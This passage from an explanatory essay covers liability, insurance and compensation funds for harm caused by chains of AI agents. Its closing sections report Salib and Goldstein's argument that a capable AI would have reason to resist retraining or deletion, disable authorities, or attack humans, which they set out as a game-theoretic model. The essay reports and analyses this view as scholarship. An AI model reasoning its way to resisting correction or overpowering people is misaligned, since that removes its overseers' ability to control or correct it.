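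US law also generally holds the maker of a component liable if the component itself was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in fitting it into a finished product and this made the product defective. Srinivasan argues that these rules assume fixed parts chosen in advance. Here the orchestrator hired Y's agent while running, and Y's agent then called Z's. A court would have to decide whether X had assembled a product even though it never selected the parts.

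In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over a companion chatbot after her son's suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let her proceed against Google as the alleged maker of a component, because she claimed that Google had played a substantial part in building its models into the chatbot. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the court never decided whether Google was liable. The two companies also knew each other well, unlike strangers whose agents meet online.

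Other pending cases resemble the burst pipe even less. In August 2026, Axios counted a dozen suits against OpenAI over deaths, mental distress and other harm, and also reported suits by patients who say health insurers' AI systems wrongly refused them care. More than a dozen state attorneys general had also asked OpenAI to keep its documents about the Hugging Face intrusion. None of this has yet produced a rule for dividing a loss along a chain of agents.

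### The EU's new product liability rules

European law is clearer, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A company that builds software for its own use, as X did, also counts as a manufacturer.

Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. The neighbour's flat and paintings qualify, but a gallery's stock of paintings would not, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes. A company in Hugging Face's position could not claim, and neither could a consumer whose agent had merely struck a bad bargain.

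Under Directive 2024/2853, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider how the product might be affected by other products that people can be expected to use with it, including through interconnection. This is the most useful provision for harm between agents. If Z should have expected planning agents to send its controller risky schedules, it could not defend the controller by showing that it works safely alone. The directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, add that a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour.

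A manufacturer must pay for a defective component if it authorised or consented to the connection, so X's liability for the other two agents depends on consent. According to the recitals, merely making a connection technically possible or recommending certain brands does not count as consent. If X advertised Y's planning service as part of its own system, it would also be liable for defects in Y's agent. If X's orchestrator only found Y's agent card through an open protocol, X could argue that it had not consented. Courts will have to decide whether a company that builds an orchestrator to hire unknown agents has consented in advance to whichever ones it hires. The neighbour could still sue Y and Z over defects in their own agents.

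The directive also helps the neighbour prove her case. Once she has presented a plausible claim, a court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it will presume a defect if they refuse. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The companies may rebut the presumption.

Under these rules, a company can still avoid liability for emergent harm if it proves that the science of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although EU countries may keep or introduce stricter rules in some cases. This defence might well succeed, because current tests are poor at predicting the behaviour of large groups of agents.

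Another proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped individuals and companies that have to prove fault. It would have let courts presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's carelessness had caused an AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. National negligence laws therefore still govern most claims by businesses and most claims for purely financial loss.

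### When one company cannot pay

The law can also treat X, Y and Z as joint wrongdoers. One basis is concerted action, which Yao takes from an influential summary of US tort law. Under this rule, a company is liable for another's wrong if it acted under a common plan or knowingly gave substantial help. X, Y and Z shared a plan to save on heating, but none knew another was doing anything wrong. The rule would fit better if the companies had set up their agents to deceive buyers together.

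The neighbour has a better argument if several careless companies caused a single loss that can't be divided. She must prove that each company was at fault and contributed to the loss. If their liability is joint and several, she may demand the whole loss from any one of them, and that company must then recover the others' shares. If their liability is separate, each company owes only its own share.

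Suppose that the court assigns 50 per cent of the fault to X, which knew the building, 30 per cent to Y and 20 per cent to Z, and that X has become insolvent.

| | X pays | Y pays | Z pays | The neighbour receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate liability | $0 | $270,000 | $180,000 | $450,000 |
| Joint and several liability | $0 | $540,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 |

The second row assumes that Y and Z split X's share in proportion to their own fault. If Z were insolvent too, Y would have to pay the full $900,000.

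The EU directive lets a claimant hold companies jointly and severally liable when two or more are liable for the same damage. In the US, the rule depends on the state. California applies joint and several liability to economic losses such as repair costs, but not to distress. In Texas, a defendant generally has to pay more than its share only if that share exceeds 50 per cent, so the neighbour would usually collect only $450,000 there.

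Defenders of separate liability think it unfair for Z, which bears a fifth of the fault, to pay twice its share because a company it never dealt with has gone bankrupt. Large developers could also become the default payers for every small firm whose agents call theirs, and might respond by refusing to deal with small firms. Opponents reply that someone must bear X's share, and the neighbour is the only one who did nothing wrong. Y and Z can also ask for proof that a partner can pay before their agents accept a job, whereas the neighbour could not. This reply is persuasive where agents can check one another's finances quickly and cheaply. It is weaker for Z, whose immediate client was Y and which might not have known that X existed.

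### How sharing a loss weakens the reason for care

Liability should also give companies a reason to prevent accidents. Suppose that an accident costing $900,000 has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that each of three companies can lower this chance by three percentage points if it spends $20,000 on care. Each company's care saves 0.03 × $900,000 = $27,000 on average, which is more than it costs. If all three take care, the chance of an accident falls to 1 per cent, and the combined cost of expected harm and care falls from $90,000 to $69,000.

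But if each company expects to pay a third of any loss, it gains only $9,000 from its own care and will not spend $20,000 to get it. In general, a company with share *s* of the loss takes care only if

*s* × $27,000 > $20,000,

which requires a share of more than 74 per cent. At most one of the three can have a share that large, so no way of dividing the loss in advance will persuade all of them. The economist Bengt Holmström proved a general version of this in 1982. A team that divides the whole of its joint result among its members cannot give every member the full incentive to work.

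Joint and several liability does not solve the problem. If all three companies are solvent, they settle up afterwards and end with the same shares as before. If X is insolvent, Y would bear 60 per cent of the loss under the fault shares calculated earlier, but even then taking care would save Y only $16,200.

A negligence rule works differently because it makes payment depend on conduct. Judge Learned Hand, who decided *The T.J. Hooper*, later proposed that a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution would be expected to prevent. By that test each company should spend the $20,000. If a court can observe who did, it can excuse the careful companies and divide the loss among the careless ones. X then faces these costs if it skips care:

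| The other two companies | Chance of an accident | X's share of the loss | X's expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 4% | All | $36,000 |
| Only one takes care | 7% | Half | $31,500 |
| Neither takes care | 10% | A third | $30,000 |

Skipping care costs each of X, Y and Z more than $20,000, whatever the others do, so all three take care.

This result depends on what the court can see. It could easily check whether Z's agent asks for confirmation before disabling frost protection, but would have more trouble judging whether Y had tested its agent against enough unfamiliar partners. If courts reward only the precautions they can see, companies will take those and neglect the rest. Even with perfect information, the remaining 1 per cent risk falls on the neighbour. Careful companies don't pay for that harm, so they have no reason to consider it when they decide how many buildings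 to hand over to agents.

### When nobody can trace the cause

The calculation also assumed that every careless company must help pay, but a court normally asks whether a company's carelessness caused this accident. Suppose each precaution guards against a different fault, no logs survive, and nobody can tell which fault burst the pipe.

If X was the only careless company, three of the four remaining percentage points of risk came from its carelessness. X was therefore 75 per cent likely to be the cause, and the neighbour wins. If all three were careless, each was only 30 per cent likely to be the cause. That falls short of the "more likely than not" standard, so the neighbour loses against all three, even though there was a 90 per cent chance that carelessness by one of them caused the harm. A company that expects the others to be careless therefore no longer gains by taking care.

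The California Supreme Court faced this problem in *Summers v. Tice* (1948), where two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one pellet hit a companion's eye. The victim could not know whose pellet it was, so the court held each hunter liable unless he could prove that it was not his. This rule suits the burst pipe fairly well if the neighbour can show that all three companies were careless. It is harsher on the companies than on the hunters, because each company probably did not cause the damage.

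Market-share liability goes further, since it can apply when the victim cannot even identify the possible culprits. It comes from *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a case about DES, a drug that many companies sold to pregnant women and that caused cancer in some of their daughters years later. The daughters could not find out which company had made the pills their mothers took. The court let them sue companies that had together supplied a substantial share of the market, and made each liable in proportion to its sales.

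This approach worked for DES because the companies sold essentially the same drug, so a company with 20 per cent of sales had probably caused about 20 per cent of the injuries. Agents differ much more from one another. Three makers of heating controllers might have 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the market. If the two larger makers' controllers cause one accident per thousand buildings and the smallest maker's cause ten, the smallest maker is responsible for more than half of all accidents but pays for only a tenth of them. Its competitors pay most of the cost of its poor design, which weakens every maker's reason to improve.

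Market share is also the wrong measure for X, Y and Z. The neighbour can find out who took part, and Z's sales to other customers have no bearing on whether its agent caused this accident. The method would fit better if many deployers ran nearly identical copies of one openly available agent, one unidentified copy did the damage, and a registry recorded how many copies each deployer ran.

A court could instead make each of the three companies pay a share of the loss equal to the probability that its carelessness caused it. If all three were careless, each would pay 30 per cent, or $270,000. With a 10 per cent chance of an accident, each company's expected payment would be $27,000. If only X was careless, it would pay 75 per cent of the loss, but the chance of an accident would be 4 per cent, so its expected payment would again be $27,000. X's expected payment would always equal the expected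 harm that its carelessness adds, so it would take care whatever the others did.

This method requires the court to know the probabilities. Insurers might have such figures for frozen pipes, but hardly anyone has them for new combinations of agents. Mandatory logs would be a better remedy where practical, because courts would have to guess in fewer cases.

### Strict liability or different rules for different harms

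Logue and the team of Abraham and Sharkey both think the right rule depends on the harm, but they differ in how far they would depart from existing law.

In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue proposes that manufacturers and deployers pay for all physical injuries arising from the use of AI, regardless of fault. Under this scheme, if the neighbour's ceiling had fallen on her, she would claim fixed benefits from an administrative body, much as an injured worker does, and would give up the right to sue. She would not have to prove carelessness or find a defect, the two steps where her claims are most likely to fail.

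Logue's argument depends on three conditions. The companies must be able to prevent accidents more cheaply than anyone else who would respond to the incentive. Consumers must have little reason to avoid risky products, partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for using them. The remaining accidents must be separate events that companies can insure against. These conditions seem plausible for burst pipes and falling ceilings. Companies would also have to pay for the 1 per cent risk that a negligence rule leaves with the victim.

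A falling market can cause investment losses for every customer of an AI adviser at once, and no adviser can prevent that or easily insure against it. For financial and legal AI, Logue would therefore rely on existing duties of care and loyalty, and apply strict liability only to failures to carry out instructions.

Courts are unlikely to adopt enterprise liability on their own. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that under current law they would probably not impose strict liability on AI makers if they saw AI as socially useful. Logue sketches a federal statute to create the scheme, but such a statute would also have to divide the cost among X, Y and Z. If it charged each of them a third regardless of conduct, it would compensate the victim, but each company would save only $9,000 by taking care.

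Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that the inner workings of AI matter less to tort law than many scholars believe. A court can ask whether a company behaved reasonably or whether a design was defective without knowing how the AI reached its decision. They think the harder problem is that tort law has moved over centuries towards uniform standards, while AI is too varied for a single standard. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation depending on the use and the type of harm, so a chatbot that defames someone need not fall under the same rule as a car that hits someone.

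This flexibility is attractive when each accident involves one system, but in a chain it could bring several rules into the same case. Z's controller looks like a product and Y's planning looks like a service, so Z might have to pay for a defect even if it was careful, while Y would pay only if it was careless. The neighbour would then have good reason to pursue Z, even if Y could have prevented the accident more cheaply. Choosing the rule by type of harm would avoid this, because all three companies would face the same standard for the flooded flat.

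### A presumption against the orchestrator's developer

For chains of agents, Srinivasan would require a log of every hand-off and a verifiable identity for every agent. She wants legislators to decide how to assign liability among companies whose agents combined without human approval. The possibilities she offers are joint and several liability, division by fault, and a presumption that the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless it can show otherwise.

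This presumption is reasonable because the neighbour can usually find X but may never have heard of Z. X's orchestrator also started the chain, so X can restrict which agents it hires and demand logs from them. The earlier calculation also supports the presumption. If X must pay the whole loss, it gains $27,000 from its own care and the same amount from care by each of the others. It could pay Y and Z $20,000 each to take precautions and still gain $7,000 from each payment. X can therefore get all three companies to take precautions that they would not take if each bore a third of the loss.

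This works only if X can see whether Y and Z take care, which may be as difficult for X as for a court. X must also have enough money to pay. Otherwise, firms could put their orchestrators into companies with few assets and let those companies go bankrupt after an accident. Joint and several liability for Y and Z would protect the neighbour in that case, so legislators might sensibly combine it with the presumption.

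The presumption is also less convincing when one company develops an orchestrator and another deploys it. X built and ran its own system. If it had rented an orchestrator from a fourth company, that company would have known nothing about the building and might have had no say in which agents the orchestrator could hire. X would have been better placed to prevent the accident, so a presumption against the deployer would have made more sense. The argument for singling out one company depends on its power to choose the others, and in a long delegation chain that power may pass to a different company with each hand-off.

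## Insurance and compensation funds

The neighbour with the burst pipe could win her case and still receive nothing if the companies have no money to pay her. Insurance can provide that money, and an insurer that expects to pay for accidents has its own reason to prevent them.

### Insurers as rule-makers

An insurer has no authority over a company that does not want its cover. But many customers and some laws require companies to carry insurance, so an insurer can attach conditions. Before covering Z, it could require Z's agent to ask a person before switching off frost protection. It could also send an engineer to test the agent, charge less if the tests went well, and refuse to renew the policy if Z later removed the safeguard.

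Insurance can make accidents more likely if premiums don't reflect how much care a company takes. In the earlier calculation, Z could spend $20,000 on care and lower the expected loss by $27,000. Full cover at a fixed premium would leave Z with no reason to spend the money, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer could confirm that Z was taking care and cut its premium by $25,000, Z would gain $5,000. A single insurer of X, Y and Z could afford this discount for all three because it would bear the whole loss, but companies whose agents meet online will usually have different insurers.

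Underground fuel tanks provide some of the best evidence that pricing insurance by risk can reduce harm. In the 1990s, Michigan closed a state fund that had paid to clean up leaks and left petrol stations to buy private insurance, which cost more for riskier tanks. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White found in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) that the switch reduced costly leaks by more than 20 per cent. Wider car insurance seems to have had the opposite effect. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia studied US states between 1970 and 1998 and concluded in 2004 that it led to more road deaths because insured drivers had less reason to be careful.

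Insurers' records can also help others prevent accidents. In 1985, American anaesthetists began to study insurers' files on settled malpractice claims, which showed that better monitoring of patients' breathing could have prevented many injuries. Their professional society adopted monitoring standards the following year, and both injuries and premiums later fell. Better equipment arrived at about the same time, so the study of these files explains only part of the decline.

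Cyber insurance is the type of insurance most similar to cover for AI agents, and its early record is less encouraging. Sasha Romanosky and colleagues (2019) examined policies that insurers had filed with US state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate or based prices mainly on a company's size and industry, and only the more sophisticated insurers considered its security. Insurers of agents face a similar difficulty. The reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warns that standard AI benchmarks do not give insurers the information they need, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market*.

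Insurance conditions can also backfire. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that under a voluntary industry agreement on safety controls, an insurer might in some circumstances refuse to cover a company's executives if someone had reported a safety problem internally. That would give executives a reason to fix reported problems, but also to discourage written reports.

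### When many agents fail at once

Insurance works best when accidents are separate events, so that one customer's bad year is an ordinary year for most of the others. Suppose an insurer sells *n* policies, the yearly loss on each has variance *s*², and any two losses have correlation *r*. The variance of the total loss is the sum of *n* variances of *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances of *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average loss:

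*s*²[*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*].

Selling more policies shrinks the second term but leaves the first unchanged. With *r* = 0 and 10,000 policies, the standard deviation of the average loss falls to 1 per cent of *s*. With *r* = 0.1, it is about 32 per cent, and selling more would hardly reduce it.

For example, an insurer might cover 10,000 deployers that each have a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects to pay $100 million a year, and if the losses are independent, the total will usually be within $20 million of that. If all the deployers' agents share one model, there might instead be no claims in ten years out of eleven, while in the eleventh a faulty update or a new prompt injection causes 11 per cent of the deployers to claim. The average is still $100 million a year and the correlation between any two deployers' losses is only about 0.1, but the insurer must pay $1.1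 billion in that one year.

*Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) warns of this pattern because a few developers supply the models behind many applications. An insurer could limit how many of its customers use each model. If it split the 10,000 policies evenly among four models that failed independently, the standard deviation would fall from 32 to about 16 per cent of *s*. But agents built on different models can still share an error, as they did in the search for the 93 contacts.

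Interaction between agents is another source of correlated claims. The burst pipe could lead to claims on the policies of X, Y and Z even if each company used a different model. An orchestrator's insurer also cannot inspect the agents that the orchestrator will hire next month, so it has to price a risk that depends partly on unknown agents.

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. According to aicentral's *The coverage gap*, he worries about a failure in one widely used model that leads to thousands of claims. A report led by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies and insures agents, puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) notes that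 some industry figures consider such warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new policies. The $100 billion is a scenario rather than a forecast, but insurers would still face the problem of correlated claims if the damage were smaller.

### What ordinary policies cover

Most insurance against harm from agents currently comes from policies that do not mention AI. Rosanes writes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* that, by the AIUC report's estimate, such "silent" cover accounts for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure. Silent cover can help a policyholder, because a broad policy may cover a loss that it does not exclude, but it also makes disputes more likely.

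US insurers can now end that silence with standard wording. One form, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), defines generative AI as a machine-based learning system "trained on data" that can create content or responses, including code. This definition seems broad enough to include most agents that run on language models. The form excludes only advertising and personal injury, such as defamation. A broader form also excludes bodily injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). If X's general liability policy contained the broader exclusion, X's insurer could refuse to pay for the neighbour's paintings because an agent had written the heating schedule.

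It is unclear how many companies have lost cover. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by the end of July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance, and a filing does not show how many policies include the exclusion. The insurer AIG asked regulators for permission to exclude AI but said it had "no plans to implement" the exclusions immediately. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they impose such exclusions, it will advise clients to use other insurers. No leading court case has settled how to read the new wording.

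Insurance can treat the victim of an attack like the July intrusion differently from the operator of the agents involved. Stewarts' *When AI Goes Rogue* (2026) explains that a typical cyber policy covers unauthorised access whoever or whatever is responsible, so a victim like Hugging Face might recover the cost of restoring its data. The cyber policy of an operator like OpenAI would not automatically cover its liability to the victim. A policy for professional errors might, but it generally requires an alleged wrongful act by the operator, which is difficult to establish when harm emerges from many agents' behaviour. The victim's cover is also uncertain, because Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) found that insurers were still debating whether an autonomous agent fits their definitions of an attacker.

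There is little evidence on how these policies perform. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, a fifth of insurance respondents said a client had suffered an AI-related loss, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses (Business Insurance, *AI-related claims emerge, policy wordings yet to change*). Kenneally's *Artificial Insurance* (2026) found that even the most relevant cyber and technology policies leave organisations exposed to significant harm from AI.

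### Specialist cover and the AIUC-1 certificate

A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Munich Re offers up to $50 million of cover for errors by AI models, and Chaucer and Armilla (2026) advertise limits of $25 million or more per organisation for AI liability, including agents' actions. Armilla tests a model before insuring it and refuses to cover some uses, such as medical diagnosis, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). From January 2027, Cowbell will sell small and medium-sized US businesses a policy for agents that exceed their authority or act without required approval, according to National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*. The policy might help a company whose agent overspends on server hardware.

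Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* warns that some insurance policies cover only a "declared and scheduled" model used for its declared purpose. Such policies fit delegation chains poorly because a deployer can declare its own orchestrator, but not an outside agent that the orchestrator has not yet found.

The limits are also far too small for the largest developers, which could face liabilities of tens of billions of dollars. EconoFact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims. A developer that does this has no outside insurer inspecting it, so regulation by insurance may be weakest for the companies whose models could cause the most claims at once.

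AIUC links insurance cover to a certificate, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents, became the first company with a policy backed by the certificate, after more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other tests, according to AIUC's own announcement, *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The coding platform Lovable followed in August with cover from the Lloyd's insurance market, as Stan (2026) reported in *Lovable gets AI agent certification backed by Lloyd's insurance*. AIUC retests certified agents every quarter, which is useful because these systems change often.

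*What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* identifies a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. It also accredits the auditors, and the company seeking a certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies similarly paid the agencies that rated their debt, which contributed to inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. How strong that incentive is depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than the Lloyd's insurers. The first of these policies dates from February 2026, so it is too early for claims to show whether certified agents cause less harm.

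### Three compensation funds

Insurance does not help a victim who cannot find the agent's owner. Other industries have created funds to compensate victims whom ordinary insurance would not pay.

| | Motor funds in the EU | US nuclear liability pool | International oil pollution funds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Usually motor insurers, and through them insured drivers | Reactor operators | Companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea |
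| When | The driver is uninsured or unidentified | Damage exceeds the insurance of the reactor that had the accident | The shipowner is not liable or cannot pay, or damage exceeds its limit |
| Up to what limit | At least €6.45 million per accident, or €1.3 million per victim, for injuries | About $16 billion per accident | Roughly $280 million per spill, or $1 billion in countries that belong to a supplementary fund |

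The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance for US reactors with a government promise to cover further damage, and in 1975 Congress added a pool funded by reactor operators. Each reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, every operator must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Because most of the money is due only after an accident, nobody has to keep $16 billion in reserve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, the AIUC report, suggests that leading AI developers could likewise insure one another against catastrophes.

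A pool like this could help with a correlated loss from one developer's model, but it doesn't suit harm from unidentified agents. Reactors have a few dozen known owners, who cannot easily leave the scheme. But people can run openly available models on their own computers, and their agents may do many small kinds of damage rather than cause one conspicuous disaster.

Motor funds are designed for cases where the responsible party is missing, but they depend on compulsory insurance. Weil and colleagues suggest that governments could require insurance for AI developers or deployers, much as they do for drivers. But a motor fund generally pays only if the missing driver would have been liable. Under a negligence rule, such a fund would pay nothing to a victim of emergent harm if every agent's owner had taken reasonable care. EU countries may also refuse to pay for property damaged by an unidentified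 vehicle unless someone was seriously injured, because such claims are easy to invent. Many claims against unidentified agents would be for lost money, and these would be just as easy to invent.

The oil funds are a better fit. They do not require proof that anyone was careless, and they can pay even if nobody identifies the ship, as long as the claimant shows that the oil came from a tanker. In 2021, for example, the main fund agreed to compensate victims of tar that washed up on Israel's coast from an unknown source. The money comes from companies that receive the oil, whether or not they had any connection with the ship, because they benefit from the trade.

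A fund for agents could likewise charge the companies that supply models and computing power, in proportion to how much agents use them. It would pay victims who could show that an AI agent caused their loss but could not find its owner. Proving the cause would be harder than providing a sample of oil, because an agent's transaction can look just like a person's. The fund could start by covering physical injuries and unauthorised payments that a bank can verify, with a limit on each claim.

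### Would a fund weaken care?

Critics of common funds can point to Michigan's fuel tanks, where leaks fell after the state replaced a common fund with insurance priced by risk. A common fund for agents could also weaken developers' incentive to prevent harm. For example, if a developer supplies 20 per cent of agents' model use and pays a fifth of every claim, spending $500,000 on safeguards that prevent $1 million of claims would save it only $200,000, so it would not buy them.

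The fund could instead base each developer's charge on claims involving its own models. Investigators may be able to identify the model even when they cannot find the owner, for instance if someone rented it under a false name. The developer would then save the full $1 million and have good reason to buy the safeguards. The problem remains where investigators cannot identify the model.

An owner who cannot be found already escapes liability, so compensating the victim from a fund hardly weakens that owner's reason to take care. To avoid weakening other owners' reason to take care, the fund should pay only after a reasonable search for the owner, and recover its money if the owner is found later. It could also charge suppliers less for agents that carry a verified identifier, which would make anonymous agents more expensive to supply.

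Shared costs can encourage members to watch one another. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US reactor operators set up an institute that inspects its members' plants. They probably feared a public backlash more than the pool's charges, but their insurer now considers the institute's ratings when it sets premiums. While the international oil spill funds were operating, large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to fewer than two a year in the 2010s, mostly because of safer ships and stricter rules. The funds did not prevent that improvement, but tanker owners had to meet those rules whether or not a fund would pay for their spills.

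## Legal personhood and contracts with AI collectives

A compensation fund can pay a victim who cannot find an agent's owner, but it leaves nobody accountable for the harm. One response is to make the AI collective itself accountable by treating it as a legal person, which can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies already have this status, and Argentina's government has proposed a type of company that could operate without employees.

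### What personhood gives a company

A company is legally responsible for its own debts. In *Salomon v Salomon* (1897), a London bootmaker had sold his business to a company in which he held nearly all the shares. When the company failed, its liquidator tried to make him pay its debts. The House of Lords rejected the claim because the company was a separate legal person.

A legal person, such as a company, can both owe obligations and hold rights. Someone it harms can sue it and take its assets, which it has because it can own property. It can also sue others to enforce contracts and claim compensation.

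The law sometimes allows claims against a thing that cannot own property or sue, such as a ship. US courts can treat a ship as the defendant and sell it to pay for damage. In *The China* (1868), the Supreme Court held a steamship liable for a collision caused by a pilot whom the law had required it to take on board, although its owners had done nothing wrong.

Legislators could allow claims against an AI agent itself, as the law does with ships, but a copy of an agent may sell for nothing at auction, whereas a ship sells for a good price. Making an agent liable helps a victim only if the agent also owns property. Letting agents own property is more contentious, because they could then accumulate wealth and sue people.

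### Can a collective pay for the harm it causes?

List's case for corporate liability begins with harm that nobody can trace to a particular person. In his interview with Franklin and Rachman, he explained that a company can be liable even when none of its employees, managers or directors is. Some countries also convict companies of crimes. He asked whether societies should treat similar harm from AI like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to hold someone or something responsible.

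Closing it this way is hard in the case of the burst pipe. If the law treated the agents of X, Y and Z as one legal person, the neighbour would win her case, but the defendant would have no money to pay her, because the agents worked together only briefly and owned nothing in common. The agents on OpenAI's message board were better organised, but they ran on computing power that OpenAI supplied, so taking it away would have penalised OpenAI.

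A law could require someone to fund each collective in advance. If X, Y and Z had each put $300,000 into a common account, the neighbour could have recovered her $900,000 without proving which company was careless. But the three companies would still have paid, and compulsory insurance could have produced the same result without creating a new legal person. Personhood adds more when a collective earns its own money or outlasts the companies that created it.

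A fine deters corporate misconduct through people, since shareholders lose money and may replace the managers. A fine on an AI collective, like one on a single agent, would work only if losing money made its goals harder to reach. The threat of deletion might deter a system that plans for its own continuation, but such a system also has a reason to resist deletion.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued in 2017 that legal personhood for AI could leave victims worse off, because people could use artificial persons to shield themselves from liability. Earlier that year, the European Parliament had suggested that the EU consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter in 2018, and the European Commission never proposed it.

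### Why Salib and Goldstein want AIs to own property

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, instead defend property rights as a way to give capable AIs a stake in peace with humans. Their argument concerns future systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, have goals that conflict with people's, and can anticipate what others will do. These systems would also be moderately powerful, with some chance of escaping human control but much to lose from all-out conflict.

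Under current law, an AI system is its developer's property. If the system shares 40 per cent of the developer's goals, the developer has good reason to replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system has reason to resist, since it cannot achieve its goals once it is deleted or retrained. If it resists, the authorities will probably help the developer, so the system also has reason to disable them.

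Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game in which humans and AIs can each attack or ignore the other. An attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, including human decisions to shut down, retrain or totally control an AI. Each cell in the table shows the humans' payoff first and the AIs' second.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
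| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

If the AIs attack, humans get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If the AIs don't attack, humans get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Humans do better by attacking in either case, and the same is true for the AIs. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if neither attacked.

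The exact numbers are arbitrary, but their order depends on four assumptions. A successful attacker can take resources the other side would have used. Attacks also destroy some of those resources. Attacking is better than being attacked and having to defend. Finally, two attacks destroy more than one attack does. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game, perhaps one in which each side prefers peace as long as it expects the other to keep it.

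They first reject the obvious remedy of legal duties backed by penalties, because an AI that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose by breaking the law.

They also doubt that a right not to be shut down would be enough. People could not credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more capable, and it would take from humans whatever it gave to AIs. Such a transfer cannot remove the incentive to attack for both sides, because each would need a payoff of at least 5,000 from peace, and peace produces only 6,000 in total.

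Trade can benefit both humans and AIs, because each side receives something it values more than what it gives up. If AIs could make enforceable contracts, people might offer them computing power in exchange for a cure for a cancer, for example. Courts could enforce many ordinary bargains, though not a treaty against mutual destruction, because nobody would be left to sue after a breach. Either side would then lose all its future trade if it attacked the other.

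With the payoffs in the table, that trade must be worth more than 2,000 to each side. Suppose it is worth *g* a year to each, starting now, and let *δ* again be the discount factor, here for one year. Peace is then better than attacking a peaceful opponent if

3,000 + *g*/(1 − *δ*) > 5,000.

If *δ* is 0.95, the trade must be worth more than 100 a year. An AI that owned property would also have something a court could take, so Salib and Goldstein think AIs must have these rights before their duties can be enforced.

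### Objections to the trade argument

Even valuable trade does not remove the danger of a first strike. A side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by striking and nothing by waiting, so mutual attack remains a stable outcome alongside peace. Trade turns the prisoner's dilemma into a problem of trust. Salib and Goldstein think law could serve here as a Schelling point, an outcome that people settle on because each expects the others to. A long record of enforced contracts might create that expectation, but an untested statute would be less likely to.

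A second objection is that human work may become worthless. Salib and Goldstein reply that people may keep a comparative advantage even if AIs are better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can produce 100 designs or carry out 100 inspections, and a person can produce one design or carry out five inspections. If the person spends the hour on five inspections and trades them for three designs, the person ends up with two more designs than they could have made themselves. The AI also gains two designs, because it could have made only five designs in the time those inspections would have taken it, and it gives up just three.

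This reply shows that some trade can still benefit both sides, but not that it will be worth 2,000. An AI might gain more by taking the land and energy that people use. And if another copy of the AI could do the inspections for less than it costs to feed a person, the person's wage might fall below what they need to live on.

Changes in power are harder to address. Salib and Goldstein base their approach partly on Robert Powell, who showed in 2006 that rapid shifts in power can cause wars that leave both sides worse off. The side growing stronger cannot credibly promise to show restraint later, so the other side may attack while it still can.

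For example, trade worth 150 a year to humans is worth 3,000 in total if it lasts forever and *δ* is 0.95. If people expect AIs to become strong enough to end the trade after ten years, it is worth only about 1,200, too little to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI that could reliably overpower humanity might not need anything from people, and do not claim that private-law rights remove every risk of conflict.

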